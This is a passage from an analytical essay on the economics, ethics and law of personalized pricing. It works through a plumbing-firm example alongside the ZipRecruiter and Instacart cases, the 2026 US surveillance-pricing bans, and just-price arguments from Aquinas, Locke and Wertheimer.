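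The finding that most customers would pay less also depends on comparing personal prices with $327, which ZipRecruiter never charged. Dubé and Misra use $327 because a maturing company would eventually have found its most profitable price, and this is a sensible way to isolate the effect of personalization. But every personal price in the model was above the original $99. After the first experiment the company raised its standard price to $249, and more than half of the customers would have paid more than that too, since the median personal price was $277.

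Limiting the data a seller may use doesn't reliably help customers either. Dubé and Misra tested 62 combinations of six kinds of information, and all of them left customers with less on average than the single price did. But prices based only on job benefits were worse for customers than prices that also used the type of company and the number of vacancies. As in the triangle, the result depends on how the information groups people, so a law that removes some of it could leave customers worse off.

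### When several firms compete

ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from rivals. A plumbing firm often has some, and competition can reverse the effect of personal prices.

The classic model is from Thisse and Vives (1988). Suppose customers live evenly spread along a road with a plumbing firm at each end, and a repair costs either firm $400. Customers prefer the nearer firm, and this preference is worth $200 to someone who lives next door to it, falling to zero for someone halfway along. If each firm sets a single price, both charge $600. A firm could win more customers from the middle by charging less, but it would have to give the same reduction to loyal customers nearby.

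Personal prices remove that restraint, because each firm can now offer the other's customers a price close to $400 without cutting the price its own customers pay. The nearer firm still wins each customer, but it can charge only $400 plus whatever that customer's preference is worth. Prices run from $400 in the middle of the road to $600 at the ends and average $500. No one pays more than before, and the firms' profits fall by half. Shiller compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm gains by personalizing its prices whatever the other does, yet both may earn less when both do it.

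Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, tested how far this result extends. They found that, for any number of firms and under fairly general assumptions about tastes, personal prices help customers as a group if everyone would still buy if each firm charged all customers the same price. Customers who strongly prefer one firm usually pay more, but the other customers' savings outweigh this increase.

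The result can reverse when single prices leave many people without the product. Suppose Ana values a repair by this firm at $500 but one by its only rival at $350, because she distrusts the rival's work. The rival can't cover its $400 cost by serving her, so this firm can charge her the full $500, which leaves her no better off. Chloe values the two firms' repairs at $1,100 and $1,000. The rival could offer her a repair for $400, which would leave her $600 better off. To keep her, this firm has to match that gain by charging no more than $500.

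In three of Rhodes and Zhou's numerical examples with two firms, personal prices made customers worse off as a group when single prices would have priced out more than about 18%, 24% or 29% of them, depending on how valuations varied. Rhodes and Zhou also found that customers can do worse when only some firms have the data to personalize than when all or none do. Many local trades may well have this mix of firms while quoting agents spread.

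All of this assumes that customers see offers from every firm. People with water coming through the ceiling tend to call one plumber and accept the quote, and competition does little for them.

### Choosing what to reveal

Customers might protect themselves by choosing what the seller learns. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) studies customers who can either prove facts about the most they would pay or stay silent, and a seller that draws conclusions from both proof and silence.

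Ali and colleagues proved that when a monopolist's customers must either prove their exact limit or reveal nothing, having that choice never makes any of them better off than a single price would, and it can make all of them worse off. For example, Ana proves her limit and pays $500, so she gets her repair but no surplus. Ben will pay $800 whether or not he proves his limit, so he loses nothing by proving it. But if he does, the firm can work out that anyone who reveals nothing is a customer like Chloe, and it quotes her $1,100.

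Partial disclosure can work better. Suppose customers' limits are spread evenly between $400 and $1,200. The best single price is $800, and half of them buy. Now let customers prove that their limit is below some figure without revealing the exact amount. Those with limits below $800 prove that, and the firm's most profitable price for that group would be $600. Those with limits below $600 prove that instead and get a price of $500, and so on down. Customers with limits above $800 still pay $800. Nobody pays more, nearly everyone who had gone without now gains something, and the firm earns more.

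When firms compete, customers can benefit even if their only choice is to reveal everything or nothing. Ali and colleagues describe one outcome in which customers with no strong preference reveal this to every firm, which makes the firms compete harder for them. Customers with a strong favourite conceal it from that firm. Both groups do better than they would if each firm charged everyone the same price.

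The model requires proof, such as a student card, a certificate of low income or a written offer from another plumber. Saying "I can't afford much" proves nothing, because Chloe can say it too. The model also assumes that customers largely control what the seller learns, but the headphone experiment suggested that this is hard in conversation.

### The case for charging more to those who would pay more

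So far the arithmetic has counted every dollar of surplus equally, whoever receives it. Coker and Izaret (2021), in *Progressive Pricing*, argue that counting wellbeing instead makes personal prices better than a single price. Both work for Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An extra dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing the more money that person has.
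2. Customers have high limits because they would hardly miss the money, because they benefit a great deal from the purchase, or both.
3. At a single price, customers with high limits therefore gain more wellbeing from buying than customers with low limits do.
4. An outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing, or shares it more equally, or does more for those who have least.
5. So it is better to charge more to customers with high limits and less to those with low ones, provided that the seller takes only part of what each would pay.

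Coker and Izaret use two subscribers to a business newspaper to show how personal prices can raise total wellbeing. Alice earns $25,000 a month and needs the paper for work. Bob is a student who reads it casually and has $2,500 a month. Coker and Izaret measure wellbeing from income as the natural logarithm of that income, and assume that the paper adds 0.1 units for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. If both pay $20, their combined net gain is 0.1412. If Alice pays $35 and Bob pays $5, the newspaper still receives $40, but the combined net gain rises to 0.1466 and the gap in wellbeing between the two readers narrows.

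They suggest charging, for example, half of each customer's limit. That may suit a newspaper, which can add a reader for almost nothing, but it doesn't suit a plumber. Ana would pay $250, Ben $400 and Chloe $550. Ana's price would be well below the cost of her repair, and the firm would make no profit overall.

A more workable version splits the gain above cost between the firm and each customer. If the firm kept half, Ana would pay $450, Ben $600 and Chloe $750, and profit and consumer surplus would each be $600. If it kept two-thirds, the prices would be about $467, $667 and $867. Profit would then be $800 and consumer surplus $400, the same totals as in the corner of the triangle that is best for customers, but this time Ana would get a share. In both cases, the firm would have to choose to charge less than it could, since it could earn more from every customer by raising the price.

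Coker and Izaret give a practical and a moral reason for charging customers less than the most they would pay. The practical reason is that a seller might overestimate that amount and lose the sale, though this risk shrinks as quoting agents improve. The moral reason is that taking a customer's entire surplus is wrong and would cancel the benefits Coker and Izaret claim for personal prices.

Even when a firm means to share the gain fairly, the customer's share depends on the firm's estimate of his limit. If the firm promises Ben half of the gain but overestimates his limit at $1,000, it quotes him $700 and leaves him with only a quarter. Xie shows that a buyer and a seller who insist on the same percentage split can fail to trade because they estimate the value of the purchase differently.

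### Testing the argument on the two Chloes

Alice is an easy case because she is richer than Bob and needs the newspaper more. The two Chloes separate wealth from need. Rich Chloe has $11,000 to live on this month and desperate Chloe has only $2,200, but both get the same price under progressive pricing.

Suppose Ben has $5,000 to live on this month. The firm used to charge him and Chloe $700 each. It now charges Ben $600 and Chloe $800, so its revenue stays the same. If we measure well-being by the logarithm of the money each has left, Ben gains about 0.023. If Chloe is rich, she loses about 0.010, so the two are better off in total. If she is desperate, she loses about 0.069, three times what Ben gains, so they are worse off in total.

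In *Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?*, Mazrekaj, Verhagen and colleagues (2024) reran the newspaper example with many different incomes, prices and benefits and found the same weakness. If the customer who benefits more is also the poorer one, personal prices lower total wellbeing, even on a measure that gives extra weight to people who are badly off. In the original example, the gain also disappears if customers lose even a little wellbeing from feeling watched or unfairly treated.

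Charging Chloe more still scores better on two of Coker and Izaret's four measures. One is the gap between customers' gains from the purchase, and the other is the smallest gain. Chloe gains far more from a repair than Ben does because her house is flooding, so she counts as better off on both measures. An egalitarian who looked at her whole situation would see her as worse off, because she has less than half of Ben's money and her house is flooding.

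Coker and Izaret anticipate much of this objection. They accept that a seller should ask why a customer's limit is high. If it is high because of the customer's income, they see no problem with a higher price. If it is high because the customer benefits more from the purchase, they say the seller must check that the price doesn't exploit the customer's need. They treat this check as a side constraint that leaves their main argument intact.

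The constraint would apply to a large share of a repair firm's work. The agent would also have to know each customer's income as well as her limit, yet Coker and Izaret want sellers to respect customers' privacy. The agent may learn about desperate Chloe's flood within a minute but has no good reason to ask what she earns.

Another reply is that such cases are exceptions, and that people with low limits are usually poorer. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that personalized pricing mostly gives discounts to price-sensitive shoppers, who often have lower incomes. Augias and colleagues also thought that limits often rise with income. This may hold for many everyday purchases, but competition can change who pays more. Rhodes and Zhou point out that customers who value every firm's product highly, and who are probably among the richest, can pay less under competitive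 personal prices, because any firm could serve them. The highest quotes go to people who strongly prefer one firm or, in practice, have no time to find another.

### Where the extra money goes

Charging people according to what they can afford resembles an income tax, but a tax authority works under published rules, measures income directly, has to hear appeals, and collects the money for public use. A seller measures willingness to pay and keeps the money. In Coker and Izaret's example, the extra $15 from Alice pays for Bob's discount only because they hold the newspaper's revenue fixed. An ordinary firm has no obligation to hold its revenue fixed, so if the plumber raises Chloe's price from $800 to $1,100, the extra $300 goes to the firm's owners. Ana's discount doesn't depend on that money, because the firm profits from her repair at any price above $400.

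The comparison with a tax works better when a business couldn't stay open if it charged everyone the same price. Coker and Izaret imagine a software company with start-up costs of $100,000 that would lose money at any single price but could make a small profit by charging customers different amounts. Mazrekaj and colleagues cite a doctor in a poor rural area who would have to close the practice, leaving all the patients without treatment, if some of them weren't charged more.

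The plumbing firm could be in the same position. Suppose that keeping a van and a crew on call costs it another $900 for every three customers. The $800 it earns at the best single price wouldn't cover that, so it would close. If it charged Ana $450, Ben $750 and Chloe $900 instead, it would just break even, and all three would be better off than with no plumber. Chloe's higher price would then help pay for a service that Ana and Ben also use. But that defence justifies charging only what the firm needs to stay open. If it charged all three the most they would pay, it would collect $300 more than that, and nobody else's repair would depend on the extra money.

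## The same price for everyone

Even if the plumbing firm needs personal prices to stay open, Chloe may pay twice what Ana pays for the same job. Many people would call that unfair whatever the gains, because they think a seller should charge everyone the same price for the same thing at any given time. Economists call this a *uniform price*.

### Why equal prices might matter

The Laboratorium's 2009 blog post *A Brief Note on Price Discrimination* describes equal pricing as part of an unspoken moral code of commerce in which "everyone's money is equal". On this view, a shopkeeper shows customers respect, though it may seem cold, by ignoring who they are. Doing so amounts to a promise not to let personal feelings about a customer, including racist ones, affect the deal.

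More practically, anonymity can also keep a customer's price down. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, quotes George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. He says that people find it "viscerally offensive" when a seller sizes them up, because they lose the advantage of being anonymous when the seller sets the price. When the plumbing firm charges everyone $800 so as not to lose Ben, Chloe keeps $300 that she would have been willing to pay. Once the firm can quote to her alone, it can charge her more without losing Ben.

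Moriarty (2021), in *Why online personalized pricing is unfair*, objects to online retailers that offer each shopper the highest price that shopper would pay. He accepts that this is a kind of price discrimination and not something entirely new, but argues that the retailer "competes unfairly". If we take this to mean that shop and shopper compete over the gain from a sale, the argument might run as follows:

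1. Any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit benefits both, so the two compete over where in that range the price will fall.
2. The competition is fair only if neither side has a decisive advantage that the other had no real chance to match.
3. A retailer that knows the shopper's limit has such an advantage, because the shopper doesn't know the retailer's cost.
4. So a retailer that uses the shopper's limit to set the price competes unfairly.

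The second premise is the most doubtful. A car buyer who has looked up what the dealer paid for the car also has an advantage, and few people would call that buyer unfair. A defender could answer that the dealer could have expected the buyer to do some research, while the retailer watched a shopper who had no way to watch the retailer. The third premise is weaker when Ben can collect several quotes, because he then needs to know only what other firms charge.

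Some philosophers also object that personalized pricing undermines consumers' role as participants in the market. People trade to end up better off, and a seller who charges exactly the most they are willing to pay leaves them no better off.

Neither objection depends on treating two customers differently. If Ben were the only person in town with a broken pipe, quoting him $800 because that is his limit would be just as objectionable. And if the firm quotes Ana $450 and Ben $600, each customer keeps a good part of the gain, so the objection to taking everything doesn't apply. Anyone who still thinks those quotes are unfair needs an argument that compares Ana with Ben.

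Elegido (2011), in *The Ethics of Price Discrimination*, denies that the comparison with other customers' prices matters. He points out that a seller often cannot supply a product without charging different prices, and that many such sellers earn no more than an average return. The plumbing firm with a van and crew to pay for is one of these sellers. In a newspaper version of the article, Elegido goes further and argues that if the price you pay is itself fair, another customer's lower price doesn't make yours unjust.

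This argument makes two assumptions, and both are open to dispute. The first is that we can tell whether Ben's $600 is fair without looking at what others pay. That would be easy if every repair had a known going rate, but in a trade where firms quote privately, Ana's $450 may be the best evidence Ben has of what the firm would accept. The second is that a difference in treatment can't be wrong in itself, but sometimes it can. If a teacher gives two equally good essays a B and an A, the student with the B has a complaint even if either grade would be defensible.

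However, we don't expect shopkeepers to judge merit as teachers do. If a baker gives a regular customer a free roll, the next customer has no grievance. But the firm makes $50 when it charges Ana $450, so it isn't giving her a present. It has found a profitable price that it won't offer to Ben.

Another difficulty is that equal prices rule out other kinds of equality between customers. The table shows what Ana, Ben and Chloe would each pay under three kinds of equality, with their consumer surplus in brackets.

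| What is equal | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price | $500 ($0) | $500 ($300) | $500 ($600) |
| The share of the gain, at half each | $450 ($50) | $600 ($200) | $750 ($350) |
| The surplus in dollars | $450 ($50) | $750 ($50) | $1,050 ($50) |

A firm could describe any of these as treating everyone alike. The best argument for equalizing the price is that customers can check it. Ana and Ben can compare receipts, but neither can check the other's willingness to pay, and the firm's estimate of it may be wrong. A uniform price also lets the firm treat people equally without learning anything about them.

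### Discounts, loyalty cards and haggling

A rule of "same good, same moment, same price" would forbid many familiar practices. A cinema's student discount would break it, although few people resent such discounts. The cinema posts the discount where everyone can see it and gives it to anyone with a student card. A pensioner discount is even easier to defend, because most people who pay full price at 30 will qualify for it at 70, so people are treated fairly equally over a lifetime.

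A newspaper coupon gives a lower price to anyone who takes the trouble to cut it out, though people with little spare time are less likely to do so. A coupon that appears only on Ana's phone, because a program predicted she would otherwise leave, is a personal price in another form. Chloe has no way to earn it and doesn't know it exists.

Loyalty scheme members often give something in return for the lower price. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found that the grocery chain Kroger tracks loyalty members' purchases and sells data to other companies for targeted advertising, according to Smalley. A member who pays $4 and hands over a purchase record has made a different deal from a non-member who pays $5. That may justify the price gap, but it also means people who value their privacy pay more to keep it.

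Haggling breaks the rule most openly. Two people can buy identical rugs at the same market stall, one for twice what the other paid, and the seller may feel no embarrassment. Both buyers had the chance to bargain, but in practice that chance isn't equal, because some people bargain better than others and sellers open higher with customers who look rich or seem ill-informed.

These cases suggest a weaker rule, that a seller should offer the same terms to everyone who meets a public condition. The plumbing firm could then charge Ana $450 if it advertised a discount that anyone in her position could claim. But making a condition public isn't enough to make it fair. If the firm announced a $300 surcharge for anyone with water in the hall, Chloe, who is desperate, would still have good reason to object, even though the same terms applied to everyone.

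### The Instacart tests

A dispute over grocery prices shows how different equal pricing and impersonal pricing can be. In 2025, the economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative and Consumer Reports investigated prices on Instacart, which delivers food from local supermarkets. Groundwork describes the investigation as its own in *Groundwork Celebrates Passage of New York's One Fair Price Act* (2026). Volunteers put the same products from the same store into their baskets at the same time and compared the prices they saw.

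Some Instacart shoppers paid up to 23% more than others for the same product, which could cost a household of four roughly $1,200 extra over a year, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*. Instacart said retailers were running random price tests that did not use shoppers' personal data. It ended the tests in December 2025, soon after the findings came out.

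If Instacart's account is right, nobody estimated what each of these shoppers would pay, and each had the same chance of a low price, as in ZipRecruiter's first experiment. This is a fairly respectable kind of equal treatment, since people draw lots when they want to avoid favouritism.

How much a random price test costs a family depends on how often the program assigns prices. Suppose half of shoppers pay $4.00 for a carton of eggs and the other half pay $4.92, or 23% more. If the program randomly picks the price for each purchase, a family that buys 50 cartons in a year will spend about $223, and 19 families in 20 will be within roughly $7 of that. If it assigns each family to a price group once and keeps it there, half will spend $200 and half $246. A family would lose anywhere near $1,200 only if it kept getting the higher price.

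Shoppers could still object to the random prices on other grounds. They hadn't agreed to take part, and they had reason to think that the figure on the screen was the store's price. Someone who knew that a neighbour was seeing $4.00 might have refreshed the page or gone elsewhere. The purpose of the test also matters, because a retailer that learns shoppers will tolerate $4.92 may then charge everybody that price, which would make prices equal again but leave every shopper worse off.

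### The new bans

Most of the laws that American states and cities have passed against "surveillance pricing" forbid using personal data to set prices, so they wouldn't clearly have stopped these tests. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), known as the One Fair Price Act, defines surveillance pricing as using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing. Despite its name, the bill doesn't require one price for everyone, and a random draw uses no personal data. Keeping a household in the same test group for months might, though, because the bill counts as personal data anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device.

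The table compares five measures as they stood in early December 2026. The details for Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey come from FPF.

| Measure | Status | What it covers | Main exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, HB 895 | In force since 1 October 2026 | Untaxed food from stores of at least 15,000 square feet and from delivery services; higher prices only | Promotions, loyalty schemes, subscriptions, costs, customer's consent | Attorney general, after 45 days to put things right |
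| Connecticut, SB 4 | Takes effect 1 February 2027 | Physical and digital goods from retailers; food delivery services | Posted discounts, loyalty schemes, differences in cost or timing | Attorney general |
| New Jersey, Fair Price Protection Act | Main ban takes effect 1 August 2027 | Groceries and household supplies from any seller | Costs, public group discounts, loyalty schemes | Attorney general; shoppers can sue for triple damages |
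| New York City, Int. 891 | Council passed it on 12 November; awaiting the mayor's signature | Goods and services generally | Genuine discounts, some regulated activity | City agency; up to $1,000 per violation |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Legislature passed it in June; awaiting the governor's decision | Consumer goods and services generally | Loyalty schemes, declared groups, past purchases, credit, insurance | Attorney general; up to $5,000, then $20,000 for each repeat |

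In October 2026, Seattle became the first American city to ban personalized prices, when its mayor signed a law that covers groceries. New York City's council approved a wider bill by 44 votes to 5 (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 891*, 2026), but Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who supports it, had not signed it as of 4 December. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on the state bill, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and campaigners worry that she will demand amendments before signing it. If she approves the bill, it will take effect 180 days later and replace New York's existing duty to disclose personalized prices with a ban.

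Two other states came close. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed HB26-1210 on 2 June. California's AB 2564 passed the Assembly and then the Senate, but the Assembly had to vote again on the final text by midnight on the last day of the session. Novak (2026) reports in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* that it didn't. In *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear*, Consumer Watchdog blames the Assembly for declining to hold the vote.

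The definitions differ in ways that would matter to a firm with a quoting agent. Connecticut's definition covers prices for groups as well as individuals, but only where the seller uses personal data collected through some technology. New Jersey's includes data that the seller has inferred and prices that an automated system only recommends, so the law would still apply if an employee approved each recommendation. New York's state bill also forbids companies to collect or share personal data for surveillance pricing, so a supplier of customer profiles could break the law without setting a price.

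Whether the fines deter anyone depends on how often sellers get caught. If the plumbing firm makes an extra $300 by quoting Chloe $1,100 instead of $800, a $1,000 fine removes the profit only if the city catches at least 30% of such quotes. With a $20,000 fine, catching 1.5% is enough. Customers rarely see one another's prices, so the city could catch very few of these quotes. The city also lets small businesses avoid the fine if they correct the problem right away, according to WNYC's *NYC is one step closer to banning surveillance pricing*. New Jersey lets shoppers sue, but FPF notes that it isn't clear how a court would calculate what a shopper had lost. The New York legislature removed a similar right from the state bill before passing it, which the American Economic Liberties Project regrets in *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026).

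### What the bans would do with volunteered facts

Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly with shops in mind, where the seller gathers data in the background. A quoting agent gets much of its data from what customers tell it.

The rules in Maryland, New Jersey and Seattle wouldn't cover the plumbing firm because it doesn't sell groceries. Connecticut's ban doesn't cover it either, since a repair isn't a physical or digital good, although the state's separate disclosure rule might. A large Maryland supermarket using a quoting agent could still offer a personal price to a customer who agreed to provide personal data in exchange. A remark such as "I need this tonight" probably wouldn't count as agreement. New Jersey has no comparable exception, so the only way a grocer there could use information a shopper volunteered would be through a public group discount or a loyalty scheme.

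The New York bills would cover repairs. Under the state bill, a customer may claim a discount by knowingly identifying as a member of a broad group, such as veterans, pensioners or teachers. The seller may not infer membership from other data, and the discount must be open to everyone in the group on disclosed terms. The agent may therefore apply the firm's advertised discount for teachers if Ana says she is one. But it apparently may not lower the quote just for her if she says she can't go above $500, because her budget is personal data and "people who can't go above $500" doesn't resemble the groups the bill lists.

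Read literally, the bill would stop an agent from haggling. Ben's counteroffer of $600 is data linked to Ben, and a program that lowers its price in response is using that data to set his price. A human plumber could still haggle, because the bill applies only to algorithms. Equal treatment can't explain this difference, since the human plumber's customers also pay different prices. Lawmakers may have better reasons to treat software more strictly, such as how many customers it can deal with at once and how little those customers know about it.

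A firm that gives only private quotes could also avoid the bill's ban. The ban applies where customers get different prices for the *same* service, and the firm could argue that no two repairs are the same. The ban also refers to a price that the seller openly offers to the public over a reasonable period, which a firm without a price list doesn't have. A court could read the bill more broadly, but its wording suits prices displayed in a shop better than quotes given by phone.

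Business groups propose a narrower test. In August, CCIA (2026) and 26 other organisations told Hochul in a letter that surveillance pricing should mean charging a customer more by using personal data that has no bearing on the seller's ability to provide the service. They gave the example of a ride-hailing company that needs a passenger's location to plan the trip. The test seems reasonable for locations, but not for Chloe, who is desperate to deal with a flood. The firm needs to know about the water to bring the right pump, so raising her price because of the flood might not count as surveillance pricing.

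### Discounts without surcharges

In the same letter, the coalition concedes that none of its members believes it is fair to use personal data to charge a consumer more than they would otherwise pay. The Business Council of New York State agrees in *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026) that firms shouldn't charge individuals more than "the standard price". Both want the law to forbid surcharges and leave discounts alone. In the plumbing example, such a law seems to allow the most attractive outcome, in which Ana gets a discount and Ben and Chloe still pay $800.

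A seller can present any surcharge as the absence of a discount. Let *p* be a customer's personal price and *L* the highest price that any customer pays. The firm calls *L* its list price and gives each customer a discount of *L* − *p*, which is never negative. If it wants to charge Ana $500, Ben $800 and Chloe $1,100, it posts a list price of $1,100, takes $600 off for Ana and $300 off for Ben, and charges Chloe the list price. Nobody pays a surcharge, but each customer pays exactly what they would pay under perfect price discrimination.

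A ban on surcharges therefore needs a baseline that the seller can't invent. Suppose the law required most buyers to pay the list price. If the list price were $1,100, only Chloe would pay it, so the firm couldn't also sell to Ben or Ana at a discount. Its best choice would be a list price of $800, with a discounted price of $500 for Ana, for a profit of $900. Chloe would keep her $300. The exact wording matters, though. If the law required only half of the buyers to pay the list price, the firm could charge Chloe $1,100 and Ben $800 and turn Ana away. It would then make $1,100, and Ana would lose her repair because of the rule.

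New York's state bill instead defines a *reference price* as one the seller openly and actively offers to the public in the regular course of business, for a reasonably substantial and recent period. That rules out a figure invented for a single conversation, but it doesn't require many people to have paid the price. A plumber could display $1,100 on a website for a year while giving nearly every customer a discount.

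The bill deals with this by restricting the discounts. A seller may base them only on loyalty membership, a group the customer claims to belong to, or past purchases from the same seller, and must offer them to everyone who meets the disclosed conditions. So the firm couldn't base a $300 discount for Ben on a program's estimate that his limit was $800.

Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* criticises the city bill for still allowing discounts based on past purchases. In an example much like the FTC's rushed parent, a retailer denies one shopper a discount on diapers because her late-night purchases and rush deliveries suggest that she is desperate. She pays the standard price, while other parents get the discount and pay less.

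Connecticut gives sellers more leeway. A retailer there may offer a discount to attract a new customer or keep an old one if it prominently posts the discounted price and the terms. This posting requirement gives shoppers some protection, because those who know about a lower price can ask for it or buy elsewhere. Maryland forbids only a "higher" price, which again raises the problem of deciding which price is the baseline.

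### Would bans cost customers their discounts?

Opponents expect sellers to respond by cutting discounts instead of lowering list prices. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) quotes Uber spokesperson Josh Gold, who warned that the city's ban would make it harder for small restaurants with limited marketing budgets to reach customers. Uber Eats lets restaurants offer discounts based on people's searches and previous orders. Julie Menin, the council speaker who sponsored the bill, answered that it wouldn't affect discounts.

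If the state's rules are a guide, each has a point. The rules would let a restaurant on a delivery app reward its own past customers and offer newcomers a one-time discount, but not single out people who had recently searched for dumplings.

One reason Polis gave for vetoing Colorado's bill was that customers would lose discounts, since he thought it would punish lower prices as well as higher ones. The Partnership for New York City, an employers' group, predicts in *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that companies facing different city and state rules would drop every data-based discount rather than risk a fine. CCIA's coalition wants the state bill to exempt discounts and loyalty schemes completely, because even the attorney general's office, legislative staff and industry disagree about what the definitions mean.

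Dubé and Misra's model of ZipRecruiter gives this argument some support, since a ban on personal prices there might make most customers pay slightly more while sparing a minority very large bills. But the argument works only if the single price after a ban would be as high as sellers' current list prices, and a seller that can no longer make exceptions may have to lower its list price to keep customers like Ben.

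Sellers could also reach price-sensitive customers without using personal data. The plumbing firm might charge $800 for a visit today and $450 for one next week. Ana would wait, and the firm would gain a sale it would have lost at $800. Ben would save $350 if he could wait too, which is why the firm might prefer a discount that only Ana can see. Chloe would still pay $800, because her house is flooding and she can't wait.

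Small firms are divided. Restaurant and grocery associations signed the coalition's letter, while Small Business Majority's *Memorandum in Support of New York's One Fair Price Package* (2026) argues that small businesses need protection from harmful pricing practices just as consumers do. Maryland may provide the first real evidence, because its ban has applied since October and researchers could compare grocery discounts there with those in neighbouring states before and after that date. But the law's broad exceptions make a large effect unlikely, and findings about food shopping may have little bearing on repairs.

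Even a perfectly enforced ban on personalized prices would leave the firm free to choose its one price. It could charge $1,100 to everyone who calls at night, when most callers are desperate and no other plumber answers, and none of them could complain of unequal treatment.

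## The going rate and the customer's need

People who call a plumber at two in the morning could still object to a price of $1,100, even if the plumber quotes every caller the same price. Some would say it is far above the *going rate*, the price that informed buyers and competing sellers would settle on in an open market. Others would say a firm shouldn't charge people more because they are desperate. The two complaints often arise together, since a seller who takes advantage of a customer's need usually charges more than the going rate.

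### The seller's loss and the buyer's advantage

In the thirteenth century, the theologian Thomas Aquinas argued that selling something for more than it is worth is unjust, even if the seller tells no lies. He reasoned that people trade for their common advantage, so a sale shouldn't burden one side more than the other (*Question 77. Cheating, which is committed in buying and selling*, in English at New Advent).

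Aquinas then considers a buyer who needs the thing badly. If the seller would be worse off without it, he may add that loss to the price. If he loses nothing, he may not raise the price, however much the buyer gains, because the gain comes from the buyer's own circumstances and, Aquinas writes, "no man should sell what is not his".

If the plumbing firm loses a $150 profit by pulling its only plumber off another job to reach Chloe, it may add $150 to her bill. If the plumber is idle, the firm may not add anything, even though Chloe's house is flooding just as fast. The legal magazine JUSTICE discusses a Talmudic case that leads to a similar rule. A fugitive who promises a ferryman an inflated fare to take him across a river owes only the ordinary fare, unless the ferryman gave up a catch of fish to carry him.

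Aquinas lets the seller charge what the thing is worth and forbids only an increase on top of that. Without this limit, his reason would forbid nearly all profit, since any pipe repair, for example, is valuable only because something has happened to the buyer's pipe. Applying this rule therefore requires a measure of worth that doesn't depend on the particular buyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) takes his measure to be the prevailing market price. That reading involves some reconstruction, because the expression "just price" rarely appears in this part of the *Summa Theologiae*, as Lapidus points out in *Norm, Virtue and Information* (1994).

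One of Aquinas's examples supports charging the going rate. A merchant brings wheat to a town where it is expensive, knowing that many other merchants are on their way. Aquinas thinks he may sell at the current price without telling buyers about the others, although it would be exceedingly virtuous to tell them or to charge less. The merchant profits from the town's shortage, but he doesn't charge the hungriest customer more.

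Aquinas also says that the just price is a kind of estimate, so small differences don't matter. He notes that civil law makes a trader repay the difference only when it exceeds half the just price. If we read this as a limit on overcharging, and the just price of the repair is $600, the firm could legally keep the $750 it charged Ben but not the $1,100 it charged Chloe. Aquinas would still consider Ben's price wrong, even though the law doesn't punish it.

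### Shortages and people in distress

In the sixteenth century, theologians of the School of Salamanca in Spain held that the just price is the one buyers and sellers commonly accept in an open market, without fraud or monopoly. Luis Saravia de la Calle argued that this price depends on the abundance or scarcity of goods, merchants and money, not on what the seller spent, so a merchant who had overpaid for his stock couldn't justly pass the loss on to his customers. Later scholastic writers described the just price as a range with a strict upper end and a lenient lower one, so two plumbers who quoted $550 and $650 could both be charging a just price.

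This leaves the problem of a price that is high because people are in need. John Locke discussed it in *Venditio* (1695), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. In his example, one ship carries corn to Ostend, where conditions are normal, and another to Dunkirk, where people are close to famine. Locke allows the merchant to charge much more in Dunkirk if people there can afford it, because speculators would otherwise buy up the corn at the Ostend price and resell it for more. He also argues that if merchants could never charge high prices in good markets, they couldn't make up for their losses in bad ones, and trade would soon stop.

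But suppose anchors normally sell for £100, and the captain of a ship in distress needs one. Locke says it would be unjust to charge him £5,000 only because he has to pay it. The people of Dunkirk are desperate too, but their need raises the price for everyone there, whereas the anchor seller raises the price only for this captain.

Locke's distinction is close to the one between dynamic and personalized pricing. On his view, the firm could charge every caller $700 on the Saturday after a hard frost, when pipes have burst all over town, but the flooding in Chloe's own house wouldn't justify charging her $1,100.

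The hungry people of Dunkirk might not find this convincing, and some economists would agree with them. *A price theory of price gouging*, by Kominers and Dworczak, counts even a competitive market price as gouging if lowering it would increase total welfare. Differences in income make this possible. Suppose the firm has one van free on the night of the frost and two callers. One has $11,000 to live on this month and would pay $1,200 to stop a drip in his garage. The other is Chloe, who is desperate but has only $2,200 for the month and can't pay more than $1,100.

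At $1,150, the van goes to the man with the drip. If the firm charged $600 and drew lots, Chloe would have an even chance of getting it. Measured by the logarithm of money, as in the earlier examples, the callers' combined gain is about 0.005 at $1,150 and averages about 0.22 at $600. The lower price costs the firm $550, but its owner loses only about 0.05 on the same measure if the owner is as well off as the man with the drip. The firm could do better still by asking both callers about the damage and using their answers to decide whom to help first, but not what to charge. Chloe would then get the van for $600.

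### The price in an imagined market

In actual markets, sometimes only one plumber is available. In 1996 the philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed that the fair price is what a thing would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market where nobody lacked information or acted under undue pressure. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, explains that this test applies only to the transaction, not to how well off the two parties are otherwise. If informed customers and competing plumbers would settle on $600, both Chloes should pay $600. Wertheimer claimed only that such a price might well be free of exploitation, not that it was always just.

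His test handles a case that is a problem for the idea of sharing the gain equally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker values staying alive at $1 million, so 99.9% of the gain goes to the hiker. If exploitation meant taking most of the gain, the hiker would be exploiting the seller. His test instead compares the $1,000 with what a bottle of water costs in an ordinary market, which leads to the more sensible conclusion that the seller is exploiting the hiker.

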